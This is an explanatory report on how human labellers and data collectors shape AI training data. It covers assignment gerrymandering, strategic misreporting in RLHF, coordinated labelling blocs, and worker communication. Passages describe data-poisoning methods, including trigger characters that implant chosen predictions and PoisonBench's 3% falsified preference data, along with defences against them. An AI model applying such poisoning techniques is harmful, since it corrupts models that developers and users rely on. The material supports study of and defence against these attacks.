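The researchers tested this with DICES, a dataset in which many people had judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. They predicted each person's judgments from their past judgments of similar conversations, chose the assignment of people to conversations with the most predicted "unsafe" labels, and then looked up the real labels. They trained a small language model on the average label for each conversation. The table compares the share of new conversations that this model flagged as unsafe with the average for six assignments made without looking at anyone's judgments.

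| Design | Labellers | Items per labeller | Change in unsafe flags (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| S2 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| BASE | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| LARGER | 144 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The 63-point change is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. S1 and S2 use the same dataset and number of judgments, and differ only in which conversations the researchers used for training and testing. With a second language model, the increase was also much larger on S1 (37.0 points) than on S2 (2.4 points).

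LARGER is the least certain result. The researchers first compared it with two ordinary assignments and found a change of −5.5 points. They later used six, and nearly all of the difference between the two results came from the new comparison group. Models trained on the six ordinary assignments disagreed with one another on 13% of decisions in this design, so even an unmanipulated assignment can noticeably affect the model.

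The results for video were steadier. Forty-eight people had rated how hazardous they found short clips of road traffic. The researchers assigned each person 18 clips, with three people per clip, and trained an image model on the average ratings. When the collector chose assignments to raise the ratings, the model's ratings of new clips rose by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of clips rated above 50 rose by 12.5 percentage points. When the collector chose assignments to lower them, the model's ratings fell by 3.5 points and the share by 9.5 percentage points. With six people per clip, the model's ratings still rose by 3.9 points in the first case and fell by 2.5 in the second.

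The collector could do this because they knew individuals' past ratings. The gap between the high-aiming and low-aiming models was 2.3 points when the collector could link 16 past ratings to each person, 4.9 with 64, and 7.0 with all 288. The gap disappeared when the researchers kept each person's history but shuffled which clip each deviation from the predicted rating belonged to.

Liu and colleagues also prove that honest answers can produce results that the group as a whole rejects. In one example, 27 people each rank three options, and on every pair 15 of them prefer one option and 12 the other. If each person judges only one pair, and each pair gets nine judgments, there is a way to assign the pairs that reverses all three results, each by 6 to 3. The researchers designed these rankings for the proof, but they also tested reassignment on real data, setting 120 target patterns of labels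 for the DICES dataset. A collector who could see every judgment in advance could reach 91 of them by reassigning labellers who all answered honestly.

Limiting the collector's discretion was the most effective remedy. When a rule that ignored people's judgments fixed half of the video assignments in advance, the gap between the high-aiming and low-aiming models fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with a different image model. The project still collected all 864 ratings. Quotas on how many clips of each type a person rated also narrowed the gap, but similar quotas did not clearly help with the chatbot conversations. Correcting the finished model's scores against a separate set of ratings also reduced the shifts. After the more flexible of two corrections, neither shift in the share of high ratings was distinguishable from zero.

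These experiments replayed old judgments and are not evidence that any company assigns work this way on purpose. But a vendor that stores its workers' past labels has the information it would need to do so. It might also produce a similar effect by accident, for example by sending medical questions to workers it considers good at them who happen to be stricter about medicine.

The experiments also count against the strongest version of the claim that labellers have little influence, because a collector can steer a model only if labellers disagree and the model learns from their disagreement. Whoever assigns the work decides which of the labellers' opinions the model learns from on each subject.

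### When may a developer overrule a labeller?

Whether this control is objectionable depends on what labellers are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. In the extension model, labellers apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. In the evidence model, they provide information about facts or about the views of a community. In the authority model, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

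OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is Coyne's clearest example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn down labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under extension, a developer may overrule any label it dislikes, because a label that departs from the developer's view is a mistake.

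Under the evidence model, a developer needs a reason to think a label is wrong before overriding it, such as a pharmacist's correction of a dosage label. But if the developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, a dissenting label is part of the answer, and deleting it makes the estimate worse. Anthropic's researchers came closer to this model in 2022, when they let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. They also discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which Coyne thinks diluted their independent judgment.

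The authority model gives a developer the least freedom to overrule labellers. Coyne does not think a lone crowd worker has this authority. A group might acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by their decisions. The gerrymandering results suggest that the developer would also have to give up some control over assignments, because even a perfectly representative group can produce a slanted model if the developer controls who judges what.

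Coyne recommends choosing a model for each kind of question. A developer may set a chatbot's tone by its own taste, but should look for evidence on dosages and offensiveness, and seek binding public input on whether a chatbot takes sides in political controversies. Coyne also advises against hidden questions with approved answers wherever the aim is to learn people's preferences. That seems too strict for questions on which nearly everyone agrees, because these check attention without penalising minority opinions.

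These distinctions help sort the complaints that Miceli and Posada collected. A carmaker that tells labellers how to mark police cars is applying its own judgment to a matter it is entitled to decide. A company may also write its own definition of hate speech and require labellers to follow it, but it can't then present the resulting classifier as a measure of what people find hateful, because it has marked some of those people's answers as errors. Coyne warns that developers can shift the blame for a model's behaviour onto labellers in this way while keeping most of the control.

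### Decisions left to the labeller

Labellers have most discretion over cases that the instructions don't settle. The worker on the hate-speech task said that the instructions contained only basic examples, but the posts he saw were harder and he had to interpret the context himself. For the Sofia firm's damaged-car task, the client had fixed the list of parts and damage types, but labellers still had to decide where a dent ended and how severe it was. Such decisions can affect a classifier a good deal, because it learns where to draw the line between two categories largely from borderline examples.

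Someone comparing two chatbot answers may have more freedom, because the instructions are often vague. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT labellers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that this did not tell them whose idea of harm to apply. Labellers who write text also choose their own words, within whatever patterns the examples suggest. All labellers decide how much care to take, subject to checks on their work.

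Labellers have less choice of tasks than they appear to have. One Venezuelan worker said she would have picked the best-paid tasks, but the platform restricted what it offered in her country, so she took what was available.

Even a labeller's considered answer may not be final. At the Buenos Aires firm, labellers took doubtful cases to a reviewer, who could pass them to the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. On one earlier project, the reviewer had been certain that her reading of the instructions was right until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

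## How far could a labeller, or a coordinated group, steer a model on purpose?

Suppose a fifth of the people who label comments agree to mark every comment about a certain politician as abusive, whatever they really think. Five people, picked at random from a large workforce, judge each comment, and the majority decides. If everyone else considers a comment harmless, the bloc wins only when at least three of the five labels come from its members. The probability of this is

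$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058,$$

so the bloc wins 5.8% of these comments. If the other labellers split evenly, each label has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of being "abusive". Putting 0.6 and 0.4 into the formula in place of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 68%, compared with 50% without the bloc.

| Other labellers who say "abusive" | Comments labelled abusive without the bloc | With the bloc |
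|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 16% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% | 91% |

The bloc has most influence over contested items, especially those on which a sizeable minority of the other labellers already agrees with it. Collecting more labels doesn't change this. With fifteen labels per comment, the bloc gets its way on only 0.4% of the comments that everyone else considers harmless, but on 79% of those that divide the others evenly.

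Voting gives no protection when each item has only one labeller, as in many preference datasets. If a bloc supplies a fifth of the labels in such a dataset and always favours the same one of two answers, it turns an even split into 60–40, and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.41 instead of zero.

### Why RLHF rewards exaggeration

A reward model gives an answer one score based on all the comparisons it appears in, so a labeller can help one answer by lying about another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, connected this to a voting rule called the Borda count. For a set of answers *A*, the Borda count of answer *a* is its average probability of winning a comparison:

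$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b),$$

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of labellers who prefer *a* to *b*. They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers exactly by this number, given unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Roughly, training adjusts an answer's score until its predicted win rate matches its actual one, so the answer that wins more often gets the higher score.

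Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people a reason to lie. Suppose three labellers each compare every pair among four answers. Two of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Honest labels give A eight wins in nine comparisons and B seven, so the reward model scores A highest. If the third labeller pretends that A is worse than C and D, A drops to six wins and B scores highest, even though two of the three labellers still choose A over B and nobody believes that C or D is better than A.

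The lie works only because the developer asked for comparisons of A with C and D. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result of RLHF depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If the dataset compared A only with B, the third labeller could gain nothing by lying. The developer can therefore limit manipulation by labellers through the choice of pairs, but that choice also lets the developer steer the model, much as choosing which labellers judge which items does.

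People who misreport their preferences may still serve the common good. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Each comparison counts equally, however much is at stake, so honest labels teach the chatbot to mention the grant less. If the low-income students exaggerated, the chatbot might serve its users better overall.

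### One strategic labeller among many

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage this kind of lying could do. It studies methods that estimate each labeller's preferences separately and then combine them, for example by choosing the answers that give labellers the highest average satisfaction. It describes labellers by the weight they put on each feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth. A labeller who almost always picks the more detailed answer appears to put more weight on detail than one who picks it 60% of the time, so labellers can exaggerate a preference by being unnaturally consistent.

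One of their examples has only two labellers, Dana, who cares only about detail, and Eli, who cares only about warmth. The first answer scores 0.5 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, the method picks the first answer, for an average satisfaction of 0.5. But Dana can claim to dislike warmth as strongly as Eli likes it. The two claims cancel out, so only detail counts and the method picks the second answer. Dana's satisfaction rises to 0.75 and Eli's falls to 0.

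With more labellers, in the worst case a single liar can reduce everyone's satisfaction almost to nothing. The proof uses a feature that nobody cares about. A bad answer has a lot of this feature and a little of something the liar wants. The liar claims to care intensely about the useless feature, so the method picks the bad answer.

This example depends on the honest labellers caring very little. If there are *k* labellers, each honest one's preference is only 1/(*k* − 1) as strong as the one the liar can claim, so all of them together barely match one liar. The result also concerns methods that treat each labeller's preferences separately. In ordinary RLHF, which pools the labels, someone who supplies a thousandth of the data can't outweigh the rest by claiming to care more.

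A strategyproof method removes the incentive to lie, because no labeller can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of labellers, so the limit with ten labellers is 10%.

The proof turns an election into a labelling problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer, and each voter becomes a labeller who values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. If the learning method is strategyproof, it is also a strategyproof way to run the election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, shows that every strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. (The theorem covers rules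 that involve no chance.)

Suppose the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, and the others value the dictator's favourite at almost nothing. The dictator's favourite produces a total satisfaction of about 1, while the second choice would have produced almost *k*. Limiting the rule to two possible winners doesn't help, because everyone might consider both worthless.

Picking the dictator by lottery doesn't help either. If every labeller has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, the lottery always picks one labeller's favourite over the compromise that everyone would have liked almost as much as their own.

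### Replacing the average with a median

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues made extra assumptions and replaced the average with a median. Suppose five labellers put weights of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on length. The average is −0.06 and the median is −0.1, so both favour shorter answers. If the last labeller claims a weight of 5, the average rises to 0.9 and favours longer answers, but the median stays at −0.1.

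Their method estimates each labeller's weights from their own labels, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result across the medians that the margins of error allow. Estimation errors leave labellers a small incentive to lie, with an upper limit proportional to √(*d*/*n*) for *d* features and *n* labels per person. Collecting four times as many labels from each person would halve that limit.

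The central assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for instance making answers longer without changing their tone. This rules out the elections used in the impossibility proof, where choosing one candidate means rejecting the others. To use the method, the developer must also know who gave each label and have enough labels from each person to cover the range of things the model might do.

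It also needs a lot of data, because part of the bound on lost satisfaction grows like *k*√(*d*/*n*). If the developer doubles the number of labellers, each must supply four times as many labels to keep that part constant, which means eight times as many labels in total. The guarantee also assumes that the median labeller is a good substitute for the average one. That would work badly for the low-income students in the college example, because a median doesn't reflect how much a minority cares.

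Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, showed that voting on each pair of answers the model might have to choose between is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Each vote has only two options and an exaggerated preference counts no more than a mild one, so exaggerating doesn't help. But they assume that people report their preferences directly, which leaves out the step of inferring preferences from noisy labels. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that strict strategyproofness is too restrictive and instead proposes a method that limits what people can gain by lying.

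A strategyproof rule prevents a single labeller from gaining by misreporting, but a group can still gain by trading votes. For example, suppose Fay wants long answers and mildly dislikes jokes, Gus wants jokes and mildly dislikes length, and Hana wants neither. If all three report honestly, the medians produce short answers without jokes. If Fay and Gus each claim to want what the other wants as well, the medians produce long answers with many jokes. Fay and Gus are then both better off, while Hana gets both of the things she didn't want.

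### How large must a group be?

The theory of algorithmic collective action describes how people who supply training data can change a model by altering that data together. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues founded it, with gig workers in mind, in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). In their setup, a company trains a classifier on a pool of data, and a group controls a fraction *α* of that pool. The "critical mass" is the smallest *α* that lets the group achieve a given success rate.

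A group that can alter both the items and the labels may need very few members. It can mark its items in an unusual way and give them all the label it wants, so that the classifier learns to link the mark to the label. Almost no other items contain the mark, so almost none of the data contradicts that link. If the mark occurs in one in a thousand ordinary items and the classifier fits the data perfectly, the theory guarantees 90% success to a group with about 1% of the data.

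The researchers tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. The group's members added a rare formatting character to their résumés and changed the listed skill. The model then reliably predicted the group's chosen skill for new résumés with the same character, even when the group controlled fewer than 125 résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data.

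Groups that changed only the text needed more members. They had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already listed the chosen skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the skill among its predictions but did not consistently rank it first. The skill's ranking became much easier to control after the researchers replaced some of the other labels with random ones. Like the bloc of voters, the group had the most influence where the rest of the data provided weak or conflicting evidence.

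### Groups that control only the labels

Most labellers can't copy the résumé experiment, because they judge comments and chatbot answers that other people or models wrote. Another strategy in Hardt and colleagues' paper needs only labels. The group tries to make the classifier ignore some piece of information by giving each item the label people would most often choose without that information. For example, labellers who thought a toxicity classifier was unfair to African American English could label each comment as if it were in standard English.

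Success here means that the classifier gives the same answer with and without the information. For a classifier that fits its data perfectly, the success rate is at least

$$1-\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\,\tau,$$

where *τ* measures how much the information changes the labels on average. If dialect changes the probability of a "toxic" label by one percentage point, a group with about 17% of the data is sure of 90% success. If it changes the probability by five points, the group needs half of the data. Smaller groups might succeed too, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

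Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) applied this strategy in *Fairness for the People, by the People*. Members of a disadvantaged group changed some of their own labels from negative to positive, choosing the people most likely to have had a positive label if they had belonged to the majority. In a small illustration, changing 66 labels reduced a measure of unfairness by more than 75% and hardly affected accuracy. The measure averages two gaps between the groups, one in how often the classifier gives a positive result to people who deserve it and one in how often it gives a positive result to people who don't.

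Larger tests used six datasets, including criminal records, incomes and online comments. The gains levelled off once participation reached about 30%. Beyond a certain number of changed labels, unfairness rose again, this time against the majority. The researchers also constructed a case in which the classifier remains unfair even if every member of the minority takes part.

The people in this study changed labels on their own records, with no other labellers to outvote them. Under the five-vote rule, a bloc making up a fifth of the workforce could reverse the label on a clear-cut item only 5.8% of the time, so it would have to try more than a thousand such items to change 66.

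The group also has to guess correctly which labels to change. In Ben-Dov and colleagues' formula, guessing wrong a quarter of the time doubles how far the group could fall short of perfect success. *Sync or Sink* (2025) likewise found that mistakes in carrying out a plan hurt a group most when they affect the labels.

Rival groups can also reduce each other's success. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, gave groups a way to calculate the minimum success they can be sure of when they know only part of the others' plans. They checked the results on artificial data and US census data. Ben-Dov (2024), in *The Role of Learning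 Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that a group's success also depends heavily on the training method the company chooses.

Recruiting members may be harder than choosing a strategy. Hardt and colleagues suppose that a person loses *c* by joining, members of a successful group gain a benefit *S*, and outsiders get a fraction *γ* of that benefit anyway. Joining makes sense only if *S* − *c* > *γS*. A change to a chatbot affects labellers the same way whether or not they joined, so *γ* is close to 1 and even a small loss is enough to deter people. On Mechanical Turk, that loss could have included rejected work and a lower approval rate. A group would therefore need members who cared about the cause for its own sake, or someone to pay them.

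### Experiments with falsified preference data

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested how falsifying part of a preference dataset affected 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the researchers falsified 3% of the data to make models mention a particular company or political topic in certain circumstances. Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most susceptible one. Most models behaved almost normally the rest of the time, and larger models were not reliably safer.

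Some experiments have needed even less false data. *SAFER* (2025) cites work that manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of the preference labels. But those researchers could pick labels from the whole dataset, while a labeller sees only the items a requester assigns. Fu and colleagues also changed the text that the models learned from, which a labeller can't do by choosing between two answers. These percentages show how sensitive training can be, but we can't infer from them how large a group of labellers would have to be.

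Theoretical work suggests that more ambitious attacks are harder. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on how many false preferences it takes to impose a chosen pattern of behaviour on a model. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), this analysis shows that misleading RLHF may take a large amount of false data. This is compatible with the findings on narrower attacks, since changing what a model does in a few rare situations is a much smaller task than changing its behaviour in general.

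### Which defences weaken a bloc?

A requester can do a lot to protect items with clear answers from a coordinated group. Extra votes on each item outnumber the group's, and hidden questions with known answers expose members who vote the same way on everything. Assigning items at random and limiting how much work each person does stop the group from concentrating on the items it cares about.

Contested items are harder to protect from a coordinated bloc, and some common quality checks add to the bloc's advantage. In the opening example, on comments that split the other labellers evenly, bloc members agree with the majority vote of five labellers 82% of the time, compared with 67% for everyone else. Dawid and Skene's procedure would therefore treat the bloc as more accurate and give it more weight. A requester who paid only labellers in the majority would also reward the bloc's members.

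Removing inconsistent labellers has the same weakness, because people following a plan can be more consistent than people using their own judgement. If the filter removed a quarter of the honest labellers and none of the bloc, the bloc's share of the workforce would rise from 20% to 25%, and it would win 72% of the evenly divided comments.

More promising defences look for suspicious agreement between labellers, or limit the effect of extreme preferences, as taking the median does. Both require the requester to record who gave each label. *SAFER* lists several methods that filter doubtful preference data, some of which compare the outputs of several models. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which can direct a reviewer to the answers labellers disagree about. They did not test it against labellers who lie, and it would also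 flag honest disagreement.

### Evidence from real workforces

None of these theorems and experiments is based on observing paid labellers trying to steer a model, and little is known about how often they try, apart from a few cases of workers withholding or altering labels. Labels that lean one way are not enough to prove deliberate steering. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two real RLHF datasets and found that labellers' inconsistencies leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent labellers, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute such patterns to people who have no real opinion, form one on the spot or understand the question differently, but a requester could easily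 mistake the same patterns for a coordinated effort.

Labellers do coordinate, but the Venezuelan workers used their shared guides to keep their answers close to the majority's. Many labellers would also struggle to steer a model because, like the Kenyan workers on Remotasks, they don't know what they are training.

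## Does communication among workers make the labels better or worse?

Requesters who buy several labels for each item usually want the labellers to work alone, because different people tend to make different mistakes, which voting can remove. Workers who talk to each other may correct their mistakes, but they may also all adopt the same one. Communication can therefore make individual labels more accurate while reducing the benefit of collecting several for each item.

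### What shared mistakes cost

Let *r* be the correlation between two labellers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If the error in each label has variance σ², the error in the average of *n* labels has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With independent labels it would be σ²/*n*, so *n* correlated labels are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

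independent ones. If *r* is 0.3, five labels are worth about 2.3. A hundred are worth 3.26, and no number of labels, however large, is worth more than 1/*r*, or 3.33.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes. Take again five labellers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they all copy one source on 30% of the items, and that source is also right 70% of the time, *r* is 0.3 and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Even with thousands of labellers, the majority would be right only 91% of the time, because they would all give the same answer on those 30% of items.

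Keeping labellers apart prevents only some correlated errors, because labellers can make the same mistakes without communicating. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) describes work that found Dawid and Skene's assumption of independent errors unrealistic, because a difficult item misleads many people at once. It also mentions a system for linking names in a text to the right people or places, whose precision never rose above 85% however many workers its builders added. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2019) argues that aggregation methods in general did not model such correlations well enough, and proposes one that lets a worker's reliability vary within a single category of items.

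### The network behind Mechanical Turk

Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) found in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* that workers did contact each other, although Amazon gave Mechanical Turk workers no way to do so on the site and many requesters assumed that they didn't. Between 2013 and 2015, the researchers interviewed 118 workers in India and surveyed workers on four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Microsoft's own labelling platform, UHRS.

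Much of the help workers gave each other had nothing to do with the content of labels. They let friends use their postal addresses, cashed cheques for each other and warned each other about scams. When a good requester posted work, one man's friends would ring him and hang up before the call connected, to avoid paying for it.

Some of the help did affect labels. A married couple, whom the researchers call Poonam and Sanjay, passed UHRS tasks to each other. Poonam took those that depended on language, and Sanjay took those that depended on visual skills. Another UHRS worker asked her sons to help her sort search terms and adult content. A student who couldn't open his own Mechanical Turk account used someone else's in return for 20% of his earnings. Some accounts therefore had more than one labeller, and a requester who estimated an account's accuracy might have been averaging over two people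 with different strengths.

About 5% of the workers surveyed said that when they didn't understand a task's instructions, they typically asked on a forum or blog. Another 5% or so typically asked a friend or relative who did similar work. Most workers therefore did not usually consult anyone when they were confused.

Gray and colleagues also posted a short task that asked people to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3% came through a forum and 36.0% through a search of Mechanical Turk. Workers arrived in bursts, many of which followed a forum post. In the busiest periods, 55.4% came from forums, compared with 21.8% in quieter periods.

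In August and September 2015, the same research group tried to map the whole network for *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016). The researchers paid workers $1 each to choose a nickname, answer questions about themselves and exchange nicknames with any workers they knew. Entering someone's nickname created a link to that person, which both could see on a map of the network. Links earned no extra pay, so workers had no financial reason to invent them.

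The task attracted 10,354 people, which Yin and colleagues consider close to a census of active workers. Only 1,389 of them (13.4%) had a link to another worker, and they had 5,268 links in total. Half of these connected workers had two links or fewer, while one had 321. The largest group of workers linked directly or through other workers had 994 members, most of them American.

About 90% of the linked pairs communicated through forums, and 86% used nothing else. Workers in other countries relied more on private channels: 77% of linked pairs outside the United States used instant messages, phone calls, meetings or something similar. Pairs mostly discussed which tasks were worth doing, and some also discussed requesters, software tools and everyday life. Connected workers differed somewhat from the rest:

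| | Connected workers | Unconnected workers |
|---|---|---|
| On Mechanical Turk for more than a year | 54.9% | 45.9% |
| Use at least one forum | 83.0% | 55.5% |
| Have "Master" status, Amazon's mark of quality | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Average approval rate | 98.6% | 97.4% |

Connected workers also tended to find the researchers' task sooner. They may have done better because of what they learned from others, or successful workers may have stayed longer and made more contacts. The study can't separate these explanations.

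The 13.4% probably understates how many workers shared information. More than half of the "unconnected" workers used a forum, where they could read advice about a task without knowing anyone's nickname. But direct contact between two people labelling the same item would have been rare if workers had arrived at random. The 5,268 links are about one in 10,000 of all possible pairs, so the chance of a link among any five workers would be about 0.1%.

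However, workers did not arrive at random. Among the 200 connected workers who used the forum Turker Nation, 3.7% of possible pairs were linked. If those links were spread evenly, a random group of five of these workers would have about a 31% chance of including a linked pair. So a requester whose task appeared on a popular forum might have bought five labels from people who had read the same post or knew each other.

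Neither study measured whether people who shared tasks also shared answers. Yin and colleagues raise this as an open question. The studies also did not train models on labels from connected and unconnected workers to compare the results.

Labellers who work through vendors may have less contact with each other. On UHRS, which recruited through vendors, workers could discuss tasks on their own vendor's message board but had few ways to find anyone else. Gray and colleagues think this may explain why they found relatively little collaboration there. Vendors now dominate the market, so the Mechanical Turk network may not resemble the networks of today's labellers.

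Gray and colleagues recommended that platforms separate tasks suited to group work from tasks that need independent answers. They put the production of training data in the second category and suggested telling workers explicitly not to collaborate on it.

### Letting pairs discuss an answer

Experiments on discussion give some reason to doubt that advice. In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) borrowed a method from university teaching, in which students answer a question alone, discuss it with a neighbour and answer again. They paired Mechanical Turk workers who were online at the same time and gave each pair the same item. Each worker answered alone, then saw their partner's answer and had two minutes to chat. Each then submitted a final answer, and the two could still disagree.

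The tasks were to label photographs of dogs as Siberian huskies or malamutes, to transcribe number plates from photographs, and to transcribe speech recordings of about five seconds. Everyone did four items alone and discussed two with a partner. Half the workers had the discussions first and half had them last. Workers didn't know the order in advance, so those who enjoyed chatting couldn't choose to start with it. The main comparison was between the two groups' first two items, which one group discussed and the other did alone.

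Discussion significantly reduced errors on all three kinds of item, with the strongest evidence for speech. For number plates and speech, Ho and Yin measured error as the number of character changes needed to correct an answer, divided by the length of the correct text. For the dog photographs, they also tested majority voting. With many independent labels per photograph, the majority was still wrong for about 20% of the photographs, compared with about 10% when the labels were collected after discussion.

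Discussion improved the labels by correcting some of the mistakes that most workers would have made alone. More independent labels could not have done this, because on the photographs that most people got wrong, they only made the wrong answer more certain. However, two people who have just talked probably make more similar errors than two strangers, so their labels carry less independent information.

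Most of the gain came from the conversation itself. Workers who knew they would meet a partner spent longer on each dog image before the chat, about 21 seconds compared with 16, but their initial answers were significantly better only on the speech recordings. The chat logs show how pairs then improved their answers. One pair worked out a number plate letter by letter, and another decided that a speaker who seemed to say "vinning" was saying "winning", because he also pronounced "was" with a v.

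The improvement didn't last. On the two items that workers did alone straight after their discussions, they were no more accurate than people who had not yet had a discussion. Ho and Yin tested this further with questions such as which of two meals contained more protein. Talking to a partner did not improve later solo answers, even when the later questions involved the same nutritional facts. Workers who also read an expert's explanation did improve on related questions, but their advantage disappeared when the comparison group received explanations too, so the improvement came from the explanations rather than the conversations. The comparison group's error rate on the later questions was 22.7%, against 27.3% for those who had also talked to a partner, a difference that chance could explain.

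These pairs differed from friends on a forum in ways that favoured accuracy. Software matched the partners, and each had to commit to an answer before seeing the other's and earned a ten-cent bonus for a correct final answer. A worker who asks a friend before forming an opinion has less independent judgement to contribute. If the requester pays people for matching the majority, partners also have a reason to agree on an answer whether or not it is correct.

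Discussion is also expensive. The two-minute chat took several times as long as labelling a photograph alone, and workers had to wait for a partner to arrive. In *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, Tang, Ho and Yin (2019) therefore developed a method for deciding during a project whether and when to have workers talk. It takes into account the extra cost and the greater correlation between the resulting labels. In their tests, it gave requesters better value than the simpler strategies they compared it with.

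### Passing arguments between workers

Workers can also exchange arguments without being online at the same time. In Drapeau and colleagues' MicroTalk system, a worker answers a question and may then have to explain the answer in writing. The system stores the explanation and shows it to a later worker who gives the opposite answer. That worker can then keep or change their answer.

Workers had to judge whether a sentence implied that a named person had lived in a named place. The rules were tricky, since being born or working in a city didn't count, but holding national office counted as having lived in the country. Individuals working alone were right 58% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78% when the researchers used arguments from workers they had selected for the quality of their reasoning. For the same money, the full system reached 84%, compared with 64% for a version of Dawid and Skene's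 procedure and 58% for a majority vote.

In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Showing workers arguments for both sides before they answered didn't help. The researchers then asked everyone to explain some practice answers and kept only those whose explanations scored above a certain level of complexity on a standard readability formula. This solved the problem for this task, but it could easily exclude people who reason well and write plainly, or who are writing in a second language.

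Live argument seems to help more than written argument. In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019), workers with different answers argued in real time over several turns. Chen and colleagues report that the average worker's accuracy on the same kind of question rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier argument-sharing systems. The 6.8-point gain is far below the 20 points in the MicroTalk paper, which suggests that the benefit of written arguments depends heavily on who takes part. On a word game with many possible answers, live argument raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

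The MicroTalk and Cicero experiments both scored labels against known answers. Neither went on to compare models trained on the labels.

### Using disagreement to improve the instructions

Sometimes labellers disagree because the requester hasn't decided what the categories mean. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, give the example of asking whether a photograph contains a dog, where a wolf, a wax model and a toy are doubtful cases. A requester building a self-driving car may want to exclude the toy, while one building a shopping site may want to include it. If workers argue about the toy, the most persuasive may win, but none of them can know what the requester wants.

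Expert labelling teams usually label a sample, discuss the items they disagree about, revise the guidelines and start again. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) adapted this process for crowd workers. Several people label each item, and where they disagree they explain their choices. Workers then read these explanations and sort the doubtful items into groups, such as cartoon dogs or wolves. The requester then decides how to label each group, and can change that decision later without paying for new labels.

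Revolt, in which workers saw each other's explanations, produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, though it cost more than ordinary labelling. It was more accurate and cheaper than a version in which these explanations were hidden from other workers. Asking for explanations without using them did not improve accuracy, according to Pradhan and colleagues' summary of the study, so the benefit came from what other workers did with the explanations.

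Pradhan and colleagues moved the discussion to before the labelling, asking workers to read draft instructions and search the internet for images that the instructions didn't clearly cover. They tested this search with and without collaboration between workers. The requester then labelled some of the images the workers found, and the system added them to the instructions as examples. Labellers who saw these examples were more accurate, and carefully chosen examples helped more than random ones.

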